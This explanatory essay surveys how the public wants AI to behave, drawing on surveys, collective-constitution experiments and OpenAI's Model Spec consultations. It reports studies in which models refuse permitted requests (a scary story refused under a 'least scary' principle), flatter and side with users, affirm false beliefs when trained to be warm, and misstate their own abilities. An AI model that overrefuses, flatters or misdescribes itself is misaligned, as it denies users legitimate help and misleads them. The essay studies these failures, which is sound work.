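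Comfort with AI is also only an indirect measure of the values people want it to uphold. One person may refuse robotic surgery because they doubt the robot's accuracy, and another because they want a surgeon who can explain what went wrong. A third may accept the surgery because they think the robot is accurate, and so share the first person's values while giving the opposite answer. People in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable than average with driverless cars and robotic surgery, but this doesn't show whether they care less about safety or expect the machines to be safe. Worry about jobs is an even less direct measure, since it concerns what AI does to the economy.

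General values don't predict attitudes to AI very well either. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) used provisional World Values Survey data to sort 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories into eleven value profiles, without looking at their views on AI. The share who thought AI was good for humanity ranged only from 49 to 62 per cent across the profiles. Opinions varied far more within profiles than between them. The best predictor was optimism about science and technology in general.

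The same calculation for desired values gives similar results, at least for Germans and Americans. With two groups of equal size, the share of variation between them is

share between groups = *d*² / (*d*² + 4)

where *d* is the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation. For accuracy, the gap that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found was 0.88 points and the standard deviation about 1.48, so *d* is 0.59 and the share is 8 per cent. It is 5 per cent for bias mitigation, 1 per cent for safety and close to zero for aspiration. So even the largest difference between the two countries leaves more than 90 per cent of the variation among people of the same nationality.

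Other studies also found wide disagreement within countries and agreement between them. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, 47 per cent of respondents cared about hardly any principle except responsibility. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people put safety before innovation in all seven countries studied, although the strength of the preference varied.

Ge and colleagues report some larger cultural differences. Differences between their three groups accounted for 5 per cent of the variation in the importance people placed on control, 17 per cent for connection, and 33 per cent for whether AI should have qualities such as autonomy and feelings. These shares may be too high, because the researchers chose groups they expected to differ and their samples were small and unevenly matched. Still, people in different cultures may agree more about whether AI should be accurate and under control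 than about whether it should be a tool or a companion.

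## Developers asking the public how their models should behave

Even if people in most countries want AI to be accurate and safe, a developer still has to decide what a chatbot should do when someone asks for help starting a tobacco company. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for its models, the assistant should write the business plan without first asking the user to justify the business. Two people who both rate safety 5 out of 5 could disagree about whether it should.

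Developers have asked the public to judge rules, such as "The AI should not judge users", or to choose between finished answers, such as a business plan and a lecture on ethics. A developer can train a model directly on a rule, but people who agree on its wording may picture different behaviour. People comparing finished answers can see what they are choosing between, but the developer has to work out which rule their choice supports. Someone might prefer the business plan because it respects the user or just because it is better written.

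### Who should choose an AI's values

In 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, researchers asked 1,000 Americans who or what should set the instructions for three imaginary AIs: a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot employee. The options were to have the AI follow the company's wishes, the preferences a wide range of people had told it, its users' own values, or what its users would choose after thinking for a very long time. A fifth option was for the AI to consider many outcomes and pick the one it believed best for society.

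Letting the company decide did very badly, especially when the researchers asked people which AI they would trust. Following users' values did well for the assistant and the robot but not for the government adviser, presumably because a policy also affects people who never use the system. The instruction to seek the best outcome for society did best across the three AIs. In earlier surveys, the same researchers found that people disagreed about moral questions but were willing to let a process such as democracy settle them.

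The preference for the best outcome is surprising given how many people want humans to have the final say, because this option leaves the AI to judge what is best. But "the best societal outcome" is hard to oppose, and respondents had read that the AI was extremely wise and very good at following the intent of its instructions. Someone who doubts that a real company could build such an AI might choose this option in a survey and reject it in practice. The scenarios were also hard to grasp, and answers in the first four trial runs showed that participants had misunderstood what kind of AI the researchers meant.

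### Ranking statements about safety

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that consults the public about new technology, ran a more practical exercise, whose results OpenAI had agreed to consider and respond to. The project's report, *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), describes how 1,000 Americans, matched to the population on age, gender, income and region, chose what they most wanted to ensure in "making AI safe for the public". They picked one of two statements at a time and could add their own. Like other forced choices, choosing between pairs keeps scores from bunching at the top.

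The winning statement, which came from a participant, scored 67. It said that people should fully understand what AI systems are and how they work, because relying too much on something they don't understand is "a huge concern". This is a rare case of something close to interpretability coming first. But voters could have chosen the statement because it also mentions overreliance, and some may have wanted public education more than systems that explain their answers. At a later discussion with OpenAI, one participant was surprised to learn that chatbots do not generally learn from their conversations with users.

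When the organisers sorted the 136 statements into 15 categories, oversight had the highest average score, followed by understanding and governance. Performance and truthfulness came fifth. PRISM respondents put truthfulness first, but they had to describe how a chatbot should behave, whereas a question about making AI "safe for the public" makes people think of inspectors and laws.

Voters disliked extreme positions on regulation. A call to scrap regulations and let AI "run wild" came last with 20 points, and a demand to regulate AI like nuclear weapons came third from last with 35. Another low-scoring statement is hard to interpret because it may contain a typo. Participants were asked whether they wanted to make sure that "the language model does just repeat what the person using it will agree with". Read literally, this is a request for flattery, and the low score means that people don't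 want it. If voters read "does" as a typo for "doesn't", the low score means that flattery was not among their main worries.

In its response, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough testing and pointed to work it had already begun. It did not announce any new rule for its models.

### From public votes to written principles

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project went further in 2023 and trained a model on rules from the public. They used constitutional AI, a variant of RLHF in which a language model makes many of the comparisons that human raters would otherwise make. The language model reads two answers and a written principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and picks the answer that better fits the principle. The list of principles is called a constitution.

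For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults, matched to the population on age, gender, income and region. They accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted spam. The filter excluded people who had paid no attention to AI, although the rules for AI may affect them too.

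Participants learned that their input would become rules for training a chatbot. They voted on statements on the website Polis, choosing to agree, disagree or pass. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements, or all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

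The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They also removed requests that could not be met by changing the model's principles. For example, they dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything.

### How consensus scoring works

To choose among the 275 statements, Huang and colleagues used a score called group-aware consensus. Software first sorted participants by how similarly they had voted and found two groups. A statement's score is the estimated share of one group that agrees with it, multiplied by the share of the other:

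consensus score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85 per cent of each group agrees with it (0.85 × 0.85).

Suppose group A has 800 people and group B has 200. If 95 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B support a rule, 86 per cent of all participants support it. Its score is only 0.475 (0.95 × 0.50), so it fails. The formula therefore lets a smaller group block a rule that a larger one supports.

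Consensus scoring can remove minority views, as critics often object. In the same example, if 95 per cent of group B but only half of group A want a rule, it also scores 0.475 and fails, so the smaller group can block a rule but can't get its own adopted. The veto also protects only people who vote alike. If one participant in ten strongly opposes a rule and these people are spread evenly across both groups, the rule can still score 0.81 (0.90 × 0.90) and pass.

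The constitution does not address the most divisive questions. One proposed rule put the common good above individual preferences, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare, but neither won enough support in both groups to be included. Leaving both out may be fairer than letting the larger group win, but the trained model will still have users whose wishes conflict with other people's interests. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

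Chance also affected which rules passed. Statements received at most about 139 votes each on average. If 70 people in each group voted on a statement and 85 per cent of each group agreed, the margin of error for its score would be about 0.1 either way. The median statement scored 0.70, just below the cut-off, so another sample of Americans could have produced a noticeably different list.

### The public's principles and Anthropic's

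Huang and colleagues merged statements that expressed the same idea and reworded them as instructions, which gave 75 principles. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The largest group of near-duplicates had 13 statements about reliability, facts and honesty, and the next largest had ten about objectivity. Merging them kept a popular idea from counting many times, but also discarded evidence of how many people had thought of truthfulness.

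Truthfulness is still prominent in the result. More than ten of the 75 principles concern truth, honesty or facts, and others are about admitting flaws or acknowledging more than one correct answer. The public also wanted an AI that respects human autonomy and doesn't try to "control, rule, or lead humans". The principle closest to interpretability is that answers should be easy to understand, clear and concise. As in the PRISM answers, this concerns wording rather than how the system works.

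The researchers counted about half of the ideas in the two constitutions as overlapping. The public's constitution had more about objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour to encourage than bad behaviour to avoid. The disability principle shows that a rule that mainly helps a minority can still score well on consensus, because most people can support it.

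Anthropic's list had several principles with no close match in the public's, including guidance not to give the impression of medical expertise and three principles about avoiding offence to people from non-Western backgrounds. The researchers had included starting statements on professional advice and non-Western perspectives, but neither idea appears in the public's constitution. The participants were all American, and people elsewhere might have kept the idea about non-Western perspectives.

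Some of the public's principles are so vague that it is hard to imagine anyone opposing them. They include choosing the response that is "most acceptable", "most worthwhile" or has "the most good qualities". A consensus score measures how many people accept a rule, not how much they care about it, so a platitude can score higher than a rule that many people consider essential.

### How the trained model compared

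Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the training data and number of training steps. The two models scored almost the same on a broad knowledge test (72.3 per cent for the public's model and 72.4 for the other) and on school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2). On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model was less biased in all nine areas measured, including disability, age and religion.

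Human raters also compared the models in conversation and noticed little difference in helpfulness. On harm, the models were 22 points apart on the Elo scale, which turns wins and losses into ratings. With that gap, raters would prefer the higher-rated model about 53 per cent of the time. It isn't clear which model did better, because the paper calls the score harmlessness in the text but harmfulness in the table.

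The public's model matched Americans' political opinions less closely than the other model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because the public's model declined to give an opinion more often. People can want an impartial chatbot and still hold strong views themselves, so a model that follows their rules may sound less like them.

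The researchers also wrote prompts designed to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real, while the other model declined to take a view. But when a user asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model refused, apparently because of the principle "Choose the response that is least scary". Few of the people who agreed with that principle probably wanted the model to refuse scary stories to users who ask for them.

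Another principle favoured responses that show learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model replied that it was designed to "continuously learn and improve". The other model answered that it could not learn from new experiences, which was closer to the truth. This harmless-sounding principle may have made the public's model less truthful, even though the same constitution contains many instructions to be truthful. These are only examples, and Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how well either model followed its principles. They suggest showing future participants examples of behaviour alongside the rules.

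### Ranking answers for OpenAI

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports on a study built around examples. The roughly 1,000 participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States. All could read English, but they could explain their choices in their native language.

Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different answers. For each prompt, they ranked four answers from best to worst and explained why. A language model wrote three of the answers to represent different opinions about the ideal response, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models.

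Participants did not read the Model Spec. To compare their views with it, OpenAI had another of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same four answers according to the document's rules. On average, participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80 per cent of the time.

The 80 per cent figure measures how well people's rankings matched one model's interpretation of OpenAI's rules, not how many people approve of those rules. Four answers make six pairs, so if OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, two random rankings would agree on three pairs on average, or 50 per cent, and an 80 per cent match would mean agreeing on nearly five.

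The ranker could also have matched people for reasons unrelated to the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that it had already trained GPT-5 Thinking on data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. Researchers could check this by having the same model rank the answers without seeing the Spec. If agreement stayed near 80 per cent, the figure would reflect the model's training more than the public's view of the rules.

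Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and expressing uncertainty. Disagreement was mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. This fits the differing views on guardrails among PRISM respondents.

High agreement may also show only that the rules are inoffensive, since participants have to rank one of the four answers first even if none is what they would have asked for. Offending few people is a reasonable aim for a default, which has to serve users who haven't stated a preference. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users can change many defaults, such as tone, and can override even truthfulness and objectivity if they ask explicitly. This defence doesn't extend to the hard rules, which users cannot change, and several of the largest disagreements were about content that hard rules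 restrict.

### What OpenAI changed and what it declined

OpenAI's researchers looked for changes that would bring the Spec closer to what participants wanted. In one approach, a model searched for disagreements between participants and the Spec, proposed new wording and tested whether it improved the match. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted proposals. The researcher noticed that participants would want the assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the model had missed. However, a researcher could not read every response if many more people took part.

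OpenAI adopted a proposal on political persuasion. The October 2025 Spec allows political content for a broad audience regardless of topic, politician or party, so the assistant may write a persuasive speech for a particular candidate. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), the earlier wording already allowed general persuasive content, so the change mainly clarified which subjects that permission covered.

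OpenAI did not adopt two proposals that would have loosened the rules more. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports substantial support among participants for allowing political content tailored to particular people, which OpenAI rejected because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI deferred pending more research and product work.

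The ban on tailored persuasion applies even to people who ask to be persuaded. In one of the Spec's examples, a 41-year-old father of two asks the assistant to change his mind about a candidate. The assistant may give him relevant information and general arguments for the other side, but it may not design an appeal around his circumstances. OpenAI reasons that otherwise anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate. A participant judging only this conversation would have little reason to consider that loophole.

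### Later rounds in 2026

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) gives the reasons behind the rankings in OpenAI's study. Participants had also rated criteria for what a good answer to each prompt should do or avoid, on a scale from −10 to 10, and could write their own. After cleaning, the full dataset contains about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that the researchers considered compatible.

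The shorter version is another form of consensus scoring, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views of the people surveyed. In one prompt, a parent wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The four criteria include using a neutral tone without personal opinions and affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A parent with traditional religious beliefs would hardly consider that affirmation neutral.

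The full version keeps minority views and can give them considerable weight. When scoring an answer, the researchers multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If the averages are equal, a criterion rated by 16 people counts only twice as much as one rated by a single person. Participants did not see each other's written criteria, so a criterion with a single rating may be one person's unusual request.

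To test the scores, 982 people, 297 of them new to the study, ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals agreed with the scores about which of two answers was better a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75 per cent of pairs, and the short version, which left out the conflicting criteria, did as well as the full one. But a comparison with the combined ranking can't show how well the short version serves people whose views are far from the average.

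OpenAI updated the Spec again on 18 August, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The update clarified how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises, and added a section on being clear about what a model can do. The notes do not link any of these changes to a public survey.

### Who keeps the final say

In all these exercises, the organisers decided what to ask. The Collective Intelligence Project wrote 92 of the 136 statements in the 2023 ranking, Huang and colleagues decided which statements were relevant, and OpenAI chose the prompts. The organisers didn't necessarily decide the results, though. Participants wrote the other 44 statements in the 2023 exercise, including all of the top five. Huang and colleagues also published their data, as did OpenAI, so outsiders can check whether another way of counting would have led to different rules, but they can't find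 out how participants would have answered questions that weren't asked.

Developers also decide what to do with the results. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from across the company approve the final version, with public feedback as one of several inputs. The company argues that some risks, such as mass political manipulation, do not show up when people judge one conversation at a time. That is a good reason to consult experts before adopting a popular proposal, but an outside body could do this as well as the company could. The 2022 respondents also disliked leaving such choices to companies.

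Participants could also consider these risks if they had the time and information that members of citizens' juries get. Huang and colleagues and OpenAI both recommend more deliberation in future studies. An easier improvement would be for developers to show participants the proposed rules before adopting them. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not do this in 2025 and so may have misread what people meant. It could have contacted participants again, since 685 of them later returned to rank answers for CoVal.

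## What people choose when they use AI, compared with what they say

The people who ranked answers for OpenAI knew they were helping to judge a model's behaviour. Ordinary users make quicker choices, such as which reply to accept or whose advice to follow, and these may not match what they say they want in a survey. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale looked for such a mismatch among participants in the PRISM survey, 49 per cent of whom had asked for truthfulness. They checked the facts in a random sample of 50 of the participants' conversations with chatbots.

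### Errors in PRISM conversations

They spent up to 30 minutes on each claim and counted it as probably unsubstantiated if they found no reputable source in that time. Most conversations contained little to check because people had asked for recipes, cities to visit, emotional support or views on politics and morals. Twelve responses contained factual claims, and nine of those responses had at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the answer with the most errors.

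Many of the errors would have been hard to spot. The chatbots gave figures that were slightly off, or invented books and attributed them to real authors. Some repeated dubious statistics that also appear in reputable sources such as Encyclopaedia Britannica. One user, an expert on Italian comics, caught a chatbot making things up, but only by testing it repeatedly on a subject few people know well.

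Two cases illustrate how someone might want the truth and still pick a false answer, but they are too few to estimate how often this happens. Even if the 12 responses were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 2 to 48 per cent. Someone choosing blindly among four answers would pick the worst one a quarter of the time, so two cases in twelve don't suggest that errors attract people. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't report whether those two users had asked for truthfulness, or what else they liked about the answers they chose.

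### Whether people prefer flattery

Sycophancy is easier to study than error because researchers can control how much a chatbot agrees with its users. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit readers. In the third, participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that either supported or criticised them.

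The table shows how much the supportive replies raised or lowered people's answers, on scales with a top score of 7.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI (801) | Own conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
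| Trust in its morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People preferred the flattering replies on every measure. For the real conflicts, judging from the margins of error, the effects on quality and likelihood of returning were each about a third of a standard deviation. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random user of the flattering chatbot would give a higher rating than a random user of the critical one about 59 per cent of the time. The preference is clear, but many users of the critical chatbot must have liked it just as much.

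It is less clear that the people with real conflicts preferred flattery to truth. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, one of the two chatbots was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite, whatever the user had done. The critical chatbot was therefore no more truthful than the flattering one, and some users may have rated it lower because it condemned them unfairly. The imagined disputes are better evidence, because the critical reply in those at least matched what other people thought.

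None of the experiments included a neutral chatbot, partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement. The likelihood of returning is also self-reported, since nobody checked whether people came back.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, asked 500 participants to talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots in random order. One agreed with the user, one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and one questioned the user's views. When asked which they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6 per cent of participants chose the chatbot that agreed with them, compared with the third expected by chance. These participants were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the one that questioned their views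 were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

The same researchers asked 228 other people how important different kinds of support would be if they took a personal problem to an AI or to someone close to them. People cared much more about getting understanding and validation from someone close to them than from an AI, by 0.77 and 0.64 standard deviations respectively. Yet most of the people who tried all three chatbots chose the one that specialised in validation. Because the two groups were different people, we can't tell how many individuals would have said one thing and chosen another.

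*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (November 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with an "objective" version and two sycophantic ones. People trusted the objective version less than the ordinary one (3.73 against 4.26 on a five-point scale) and were less satisfied with it, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. Perhaps ordinary chatbots already give people as much flattery as they want. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did.

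Conversations were also about the same length with every version of the chatbot. People averaged 3.57 exchanges with the objective version and 3.28 with the most sycophantic one, so by this measure flattery did not appear to keep people talking.

### When warmth costs accuracy

People who choose a chatbot for one quality may get less of another. Many PRISM respondents wanted AI to be kind or supportive. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how training models to be warmer affects their truthfulness. They told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or facts. They then trained five language models on the rewritten replies and asked the original and warm versions the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

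The original models had error rates between 4 and 35 per cent, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, though the paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. For example, a warm model told a user who was feeling down that the Earth was indeed flat.

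To check whether any retraining would have increased errors, the researchers trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models made about as many errors as the originals, or fewer. Except for the smallest model on the knowledge test, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests could easily miss the problem.

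This trade-off may be avoidable. Instructing a model to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect than training it to be warm, and developers could try rewarding warmth and accuracy together. The researchers used models from 2024, and companies may now train their chatbots in more sophisticated ways.

Participants in this experiment didn't have to choose between warmth and accuracy, so it doesn't show which one they would give up. But it does suggest how someone who sincerely wants both could end up with a less accurate chatbot. They can tell within a few sentences which of two chatbots is kinder, but might need weeks to notice that the kinder one is wrong more often.

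### Handing over decisions

Many people who opposed an "influential" AI in the PRISM survey wanted to make their own decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases in which users might instead be giving up their own judgement. Examples included asking Claude whether a partner was "toxic" and having it make a personal decision. In some of the more extreme conversations, people asked for the exact wording of romantic messages 50 to 100 times or more, and appeared to send what Claude wrote with few changes.

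Severe cases were rare. The most common type occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though severe cases were more frequent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and one said "it wasn't me".

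Sharma and colleagues suggest that users' short-term preferences may conflict with their long-term interests, but they also consider that people may simply want to defer. Deferring is not always a loss of autonomy, since a shy person who asks for help with a first message may be doing exactly what they want. The ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and the researchers never asked those people how much they cared about making their own decisions.

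People seem to keep more control in everyday work. Anthropic (2026) describes a study in which a Stanford University lab analysed roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. In over half, people delegated tasks that affected others or were hard to undo, most often when seeking professional guidance such as legal or financial advice. But people directed the work in nearly three quarters of conversations, with Claude in a supporting role, and they mostly reworked what it wrote before using it. So in at least about a quarter of all conversations, people delegated such a task and still directed the work.

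This fits with what many workers and job seekers want, which is for AI to help while a person stays in charge. But people who set the direction don't necessarily check the result, and the lab found that they varied in how well they understood what Claude produced. Claude also sorted the conversations. Anthropic warns that a badly worded question can put them in misleading categories, and that such mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations.

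None of these researchers measured whether people read the explanations a chatbot offers, so they didn't test whether behavior matches the strong stated support for interpretability. A company could count how often users open a summary of a chatbot's reasoning, but a low count would be hard to interpret. People can value explanations they rarely read, just as they value a fire exit they would need only in an emergency. A better test would look at people who have a reason to ask for an explanation because they have just received a decision they dislike, such as a refused loan.

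### The values in real conversations

Records of real conversations may show what people value without a survey. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used Claude to identify the values in conversations from one week in February 2025. They began with 700,000 conversations and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's replies depended more on interpretation than on facts. The table shows the five most common values for users and for Claude, with the share of those 308,210 conversations in which each appeared.

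| Values users expressed | Share | Values Claude expressed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.8% | Helpfulness | 23.4% |
| Efficiency | 2.6% | Professionalism | 22.9% |
| Clarity | 2.2% | Transparency | 17.4% |
| Professionalism | 1.5% | Clarity | 16.6% |
| Directness | 1.5% | Thoroughness | 14.3% |

Huang and colleagues found no user values in 55 per cent of conversations, but no Claude values in only 1.4 per cent. The gap arose because, to protect privacy, they counted users' values only when stated outright, but counted Claude's even when merely implied. We therefore shouldn't conclude that Claude cares more about values than its users do.

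The users' list also doesn't show what they want from AI. "Authenticity" came up most often when people were writing marketing material, fiction or job applications. A person who asks for an authentic cover letter wants it to sound like them, and may not care whether the chatbot has an authentic personality. Someone planning a family reunion might mention family bonds as a value in their own life, not as a rule for how AI should behave.

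Truthfulness is missing from both lists, but the researchers had removed conversations that were mainly about facts, where users would have most reason to care about it. In the remaining conversations, Claude stressed historical accuracy when people asked about controversial events, "human agency" when they discussed the ethics of technology, and "healthy boundaries" when it gave relationship advice. These patterns show how Anthropic's training affects Claude's behaviour in different situations. Users may well have welcomed those values, but the patterns aren't evidence that they asked for them.

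Even a long record of what someone types may give an incomplete picture of their values. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people chat with an AI companion for a month. An AI then used the conversations to predict each person's answers to a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory. Its predictions matched people's answers only moderately. It overestimated how much they valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition, perhaps because people rarely bring up a tradition they take for granted. Inferring what people want from AI would probably be at least as hard as inferring their values in life.

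### Why choices and stated wishes might differ

The gap between what people say and what they choose may be smaller than it looks. In PRISM, 49 per cent asked for truthfulness, and in the experiment with three chatbots, 54.6 per cent chose the agreeable one. If the same people had taken part in both, as few as 3.6 per cent of them could have done both (49 + 54.6 − 100). A person can also want strict accuracy about medicines and kindness about a divorce without contradicting themselves.

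Where people's choices do differ from what they say, one possible reason is that they want the truth but can't recognise it. *Invisible Saboteurs*, a 2025 study, had novices work on machine-learning problems with more and less sycophantic chatbots. One participant thought they had done badly with the more sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it poor questions. Another rated the less sycophantic one as unreliable because it had contradicted their own mistaken theory. In a preprint, Cheng and colleagues found that people often called a flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair", and mentioned objectivity about as often as users of a critical one did.

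But people can recognise obvious flattery when researchers ask about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than restrained ones, a difference of 2.32 standard deviations. Obvious flattery is much easier to recognise than a wrong statistic, so this explanation works better for factual errors than for flattery. It would gain support if people switched to the accurate answer once someone marked the mistakes, or if experts chose accurate answers more often than novices did.

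Alternatively, people may want one thing in the moment and another when they think it over. The users who regretted sending Claude's messages fit this explanation, as does one result from a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. The trial's 1,364 participants either discussed personal matters every other day with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. Those who used the agreeable chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people.

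Yet the appeal of agreement did not wear off during those three weeks. People felt increasingly understood by the agreeable chatbot, and by the end they were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. The evidence that people prefer honesty on reflection would be stronger if they chose a blunter chatbot when setting one up for the month ahead than in the middle of a conversation, or if they asked for less flattery after seeing its effects.

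Survey answers may also be idealised, because asking for the truth is easy and makes a good impression, while hearing it can hurt. Some people openly defend affirmation, including a mental health professional quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of online discussions about ChatGPT. Others in the same discussions complained that they could no longer trust ChatGPT's judgement. The case that survey answers are idealised would be stronger if people who had asked for honesty knowingly chose the flattering reply and still stood by that choice weeks later.

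Researchers could test all three explanations on the same people. They would first ask participants what they want, then have them choose between unlabelled answers to their own questions. Next, they would point out the errors and flattery and let participants choose again. A month later, they would ask which answer participants were glad to have received. People who changed their minds as soon as they were shown the errors had probably missed them the first time. Those who changed only after a month had probably wanted something different in the moment, and those who never changed may have overstated how much they wanted the truth.
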